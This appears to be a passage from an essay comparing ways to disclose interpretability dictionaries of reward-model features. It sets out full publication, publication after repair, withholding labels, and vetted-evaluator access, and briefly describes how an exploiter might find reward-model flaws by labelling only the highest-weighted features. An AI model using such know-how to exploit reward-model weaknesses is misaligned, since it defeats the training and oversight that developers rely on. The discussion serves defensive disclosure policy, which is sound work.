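| Option | Who gains most | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Outside auditors, developers who use the model, and exploiters | Time to repair flaws before exploiters read about them |
| Publish after repair | People who use the repaired model | Early help from outside auditors, and protection for people who keep the old model |
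| Publish the method without the labels | Researchers with weights and computing power | Warnings for everyone who can't produce the labels |
| Give access to vetted evaluators | The developer and its users | Public checking, and warnings for other developers |

Publishing everything is easiest to justify for a reward model whose weights are already public, because the release mainly helps people who lack the time, money or skill to build their own dictionary, including many auditors and small developers but also casual exploiters. For a private reward model, full release gives exploiters much more information, although developers of related models could use the same list to check their own models.

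Publishing after repair preserves most of these benefits without giving exploiters a head start. In the invented example from the theoretical discussion, an exploiter had a usable flaw 56% of the time when repair came before publication and 99% of the time when it came after. The publisher would also have to decide which version of the model to describe. A new dictionary for the repaired model would help its users without drawing as much attention to the weaknesses of old copies, although anyone with both versions could still compare them.

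This option needs a deadline, or the dictionary may never appear. Fein and colleagues couldn't repair sycophancy without side effects, so a developer who held out for a complete repair would wait indefinitely. Thirty days is probably enough to edit the final layer. Retraining a reward model and checking it for new biases could take longer, so 90 days seems a more reasonable starting point. These are guesses, since no one has published repair times for reward models as Project Zero has for software. The publisher could release the harmless entries immediately and withhold only those that describe serious, unrepaired flaws, but the gaps might show exploiters where to look.

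Publishing the method without the labels protects a private reward model well, because outsiders learn nothing about what that model rewards. Other researchers can still apply the method to open models. Withholding the labels does little to protect an open model, because exploiters can follow the method themselves and have a language model write the labels.

Withholding the labels may hinder auditors more than exploiters. In a model like SARM, an exploiter needs only one good exploit, so they can sort the roughly 65,000 features by weight and label only the top 100. An auditor who wants to find every serious flaw has to label far more, up to several hundred times as many, and published labels would save most of that work.

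Vetted evaluators can use the full dictionary without making it public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

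Arrangements like these could cover a private reward model and its dictionary. The developer would get outside scrutiny, and exploiters would learn little unless something leaked. Such arrangements would also be a good way to study policies trained on the reward model, which a public dictionary doesn't include. But a few organisations can't try as many ideas as the whole research community, and they may hesitate to offend a company that controls their access. Outsiders can't repeat their tests, and a redaction might remove the detail that another developer needs.

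Evaluators could reduce this last drawback by warning other developers without releasing the dictionary, for instance by naming the public preference data that caused the flaw. Developers could then check their own models and remove the faulty pairs. Exploiters would also learn where to look, as they do from the rumours that Schneier describes, so evaluators would do better to send the warning privately first and publish it after a deadline.
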